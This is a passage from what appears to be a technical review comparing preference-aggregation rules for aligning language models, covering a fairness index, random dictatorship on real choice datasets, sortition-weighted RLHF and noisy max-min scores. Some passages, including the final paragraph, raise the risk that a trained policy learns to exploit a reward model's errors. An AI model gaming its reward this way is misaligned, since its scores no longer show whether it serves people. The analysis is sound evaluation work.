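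The adaptive rule switches to plain averaging whenever the fairness index is at least 0.9, and for two of the main rewards the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before PPO began. In the experiments that trained on one of these rewards, cosine similarity, the adaptive and average rules produced the same rank correlations to two decimal places, 0.28 on average and 0.19 for the worst country. The adaptive rule therefore seems to have been plain averaging in those experiments.

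### A fairness index that ignores how well people do

The fairness index in this study is

$$\text{FI}=\frac{1}{1+(\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

where the standard deviation and mean are taken over countries' scores on a question, and the index is then averaged over questions. It equals 1 whenever everyone gets the same score, however low. In the federated study it reached 1.00 for models that put all the answers in the right order only about 28% of the time.

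In the ten-person example, the index of people's returns is 1 for always answering B, which gives everyone 0.6, and also 1 for a coin flip between A and C, which gives everyone 0.5. The Nash policy scores 0.97. A developer who relied on the index would rank the coin flip above the Nash policy and equal to always answering B.

The index also depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. If the model is 0.02 away from one country's answers and 0.10 away from another's, the index for these distances is 0.69. Subtracting each distance from 1 gives similarity scores of 0.98 and 0.90, and their index is 0.998. A value near 1 may therefore reflect the scoring formula more than fairness.

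Training and scoring used the same rewards, which were based on predictions of each country's answers instead of the actual survey shares. Some of the improvement over the baseline may therefore come from learning the predictors' mistakes. Srewa and colleagues also suggest that these survey questions may be a fairly easy case for finding agreement between groups.

### The cost of random dictatorship on real choices

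Wojtowicz and colleagues compared rules using real people's choices, without training a language model. They fitted reward weights to each participant's choices, then calculated how each rule would decide the questions in the data. They measured welfare as the gain over choosing at random between the two options.

The four datasets cover which of two patients should get a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, trolley problems from the Moral Machine project, and chatbot responses from Community Alignment. The Community Alignment test had 2,387 annotators, while the food test had only 19 participants. The table shows the share of the best possible total welfare that random dictatorship loses. The last column shows how often the fitted rewards predicted held-out choices.

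| Dataset | Average split between majority and minority | Welfare lost | Accuracy of fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83–17 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 80–20 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 76–24 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 70–30 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship loses more welfare as people become more divided. Suppose everyone cares equally about a question and the majority leads by a margin $m$, which is 0.6 for an 80–20 split. Always siding with the majority produces an average gain proportional to $m$. Random dictatorship sides with the majority only in proportion to the majority's size, so its average gain is proportional to $m^2$. It therefore loses a share $1-m$ of the best possible welfare, or 40% in this example. The measured loss on Community Alignment is smaller, probably because the margin varies between questions. Near-unanimous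 questions contribute most of the welfare, and random dictatorship loses little on them.

On Community Alignment, the utilitarian rule, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than a random choice would. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested rules that maximise total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor. Setting the floor as high as possible gives a version of max-min. These rules removed the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for most of the drop, much like the hard-to-please eleventh person in the earlier example. Across the four datasets, returns varied least between people under random dictatorship, at least when the model's choices were close to deterministic.

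These figures are only as reliable as the fitted rewards, which were used both to choose the policies and to score them. The fit is poor for Moral Machine. Its average log loss on held-out choices, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50–50 every time. Such noisy estimates make people look more divided than they are, so they probably inflate the 41.8% loss. The total also adds up rewards in log-odds, which gives more weight to people who choose consistently.

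The form of the reward function seems to matter less. Adding squared terms lets a feature's value level off or grow faster. Choosing the policy with the simpler rewards instead reduced total welfare by 1.1% for kidney allocation and 4.0% for Community Alignment.

### Changing whose preferences count

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write statements with the highest expected approval from a diverse group, a broadly utilitarian objective. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) keep the usual training loss but change who is in the group. They use *sortition*, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw panels of 145 PRISM raters that approximately match the US population on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. Among the lotteries that meet these quotas, they choose one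 by leximin, which makes the lowest rater's chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation in four ways:

- on all 1,394 raters with usable comparisons
- on 230 raters from PRISM's own representative US sample
- on one panel drawn by the lottery (the "hard" panel)
- on all the raters, weighted by their chance of selection (the "soft" panel)

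GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 test questions based on a 75-clause set of principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write. It then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. With the 8-billion-parameter model, training on the hard panel beat training on everyone 61.8% of the time and training on the US sample 57.6% of the time. Training on the soft panel beat training on everyone only 52.0% of the time. The methods ranked in the same order at all three model sizes.

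Sana and colleagues attribute the gains to demographic representation. But they prove that hard-panel training, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, has the same objective as soft weighting. Better representation on average therefore can't explain why hard-panel training scored an average of 2.46 out of 4 and soft weighting only 2.01.

One possible reason is that every model received the same number of updates, so training repeated the hard panel's data about ten times as often. When the researchers shortened training to make the models change by similar amounts, the order stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly. Another possible reason is chance in which panel the lottery drew. The researchers trained on only one panel, and their confidence intervals reflect variation in the judge's rankings but not variation between panels. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were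 in the US sample.

The test also can't compare welfare objectives. Every version trains on a pooled loss, and the versions differ only in how they weight the raters. The score measures agreement with one set of principles, not the returns of each group. Ding and colleagues' experiments can't provide this comparison either, because their welfare settings only decided who received human labels.

Kirk and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that does show who gains. They let a randomly drawn panel choose one of PRISM's 21 models by average rating, gave everyone that model, and calculated how well it served different parts of the population. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that gave people lower average welfare. In the US sample, panels of 100 white participants tended to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse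 models for non-white participants. The white panels therefore do better if the objective is the sum of everyone's welfare, but the representative panels do better if the objective gives enough weight to non-white participants.

No panel could have satisfied everyone, because even the most popular model in the US sample was people's top choice only 45% of the time in opening sets of up to four responses.

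### The worst group's score is noisy

Max-min depends on the lowest of several noisy numbers, so it is less stable than an average over many people. Suppose a model's true win rate is 50% in every group, and a researcher measures each group's rate on 50 separate prompts, as many as Chakraborty and colleagues used to test max-min training. The lowest measured rate will be about 46% on average with two groups and about 39% with ten. Dividing people into more groups therefore makes the same model look less fair.

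A researcher can remove this bias by using half of the data to find the worst-off group and the other half to score it, but the score is still noisy. The researcher would need about 4,400 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models' win rates in that group, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce this number, but it would still be far above 50.

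PRISM is too small for such a test on a small minority. Five percent of its participants is 75 people, who would supply about 450 conversations at the median of six each. In Community Alignment, 5% of the annotators is 180 people, who would supply about 4,700 conversations at the median of 26. That is about the right size, although several conversations with one person provide less information than the same number with different people.

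But both datasets record people's choices among existing responses, while a newly trained policy writes new ones. To score the new responses, a researcher has to ask people from the same groups to judge them or use a reward model fitted to those groups' earlier choices. If that reward model was also used to train the policy, a high score may only mean the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.
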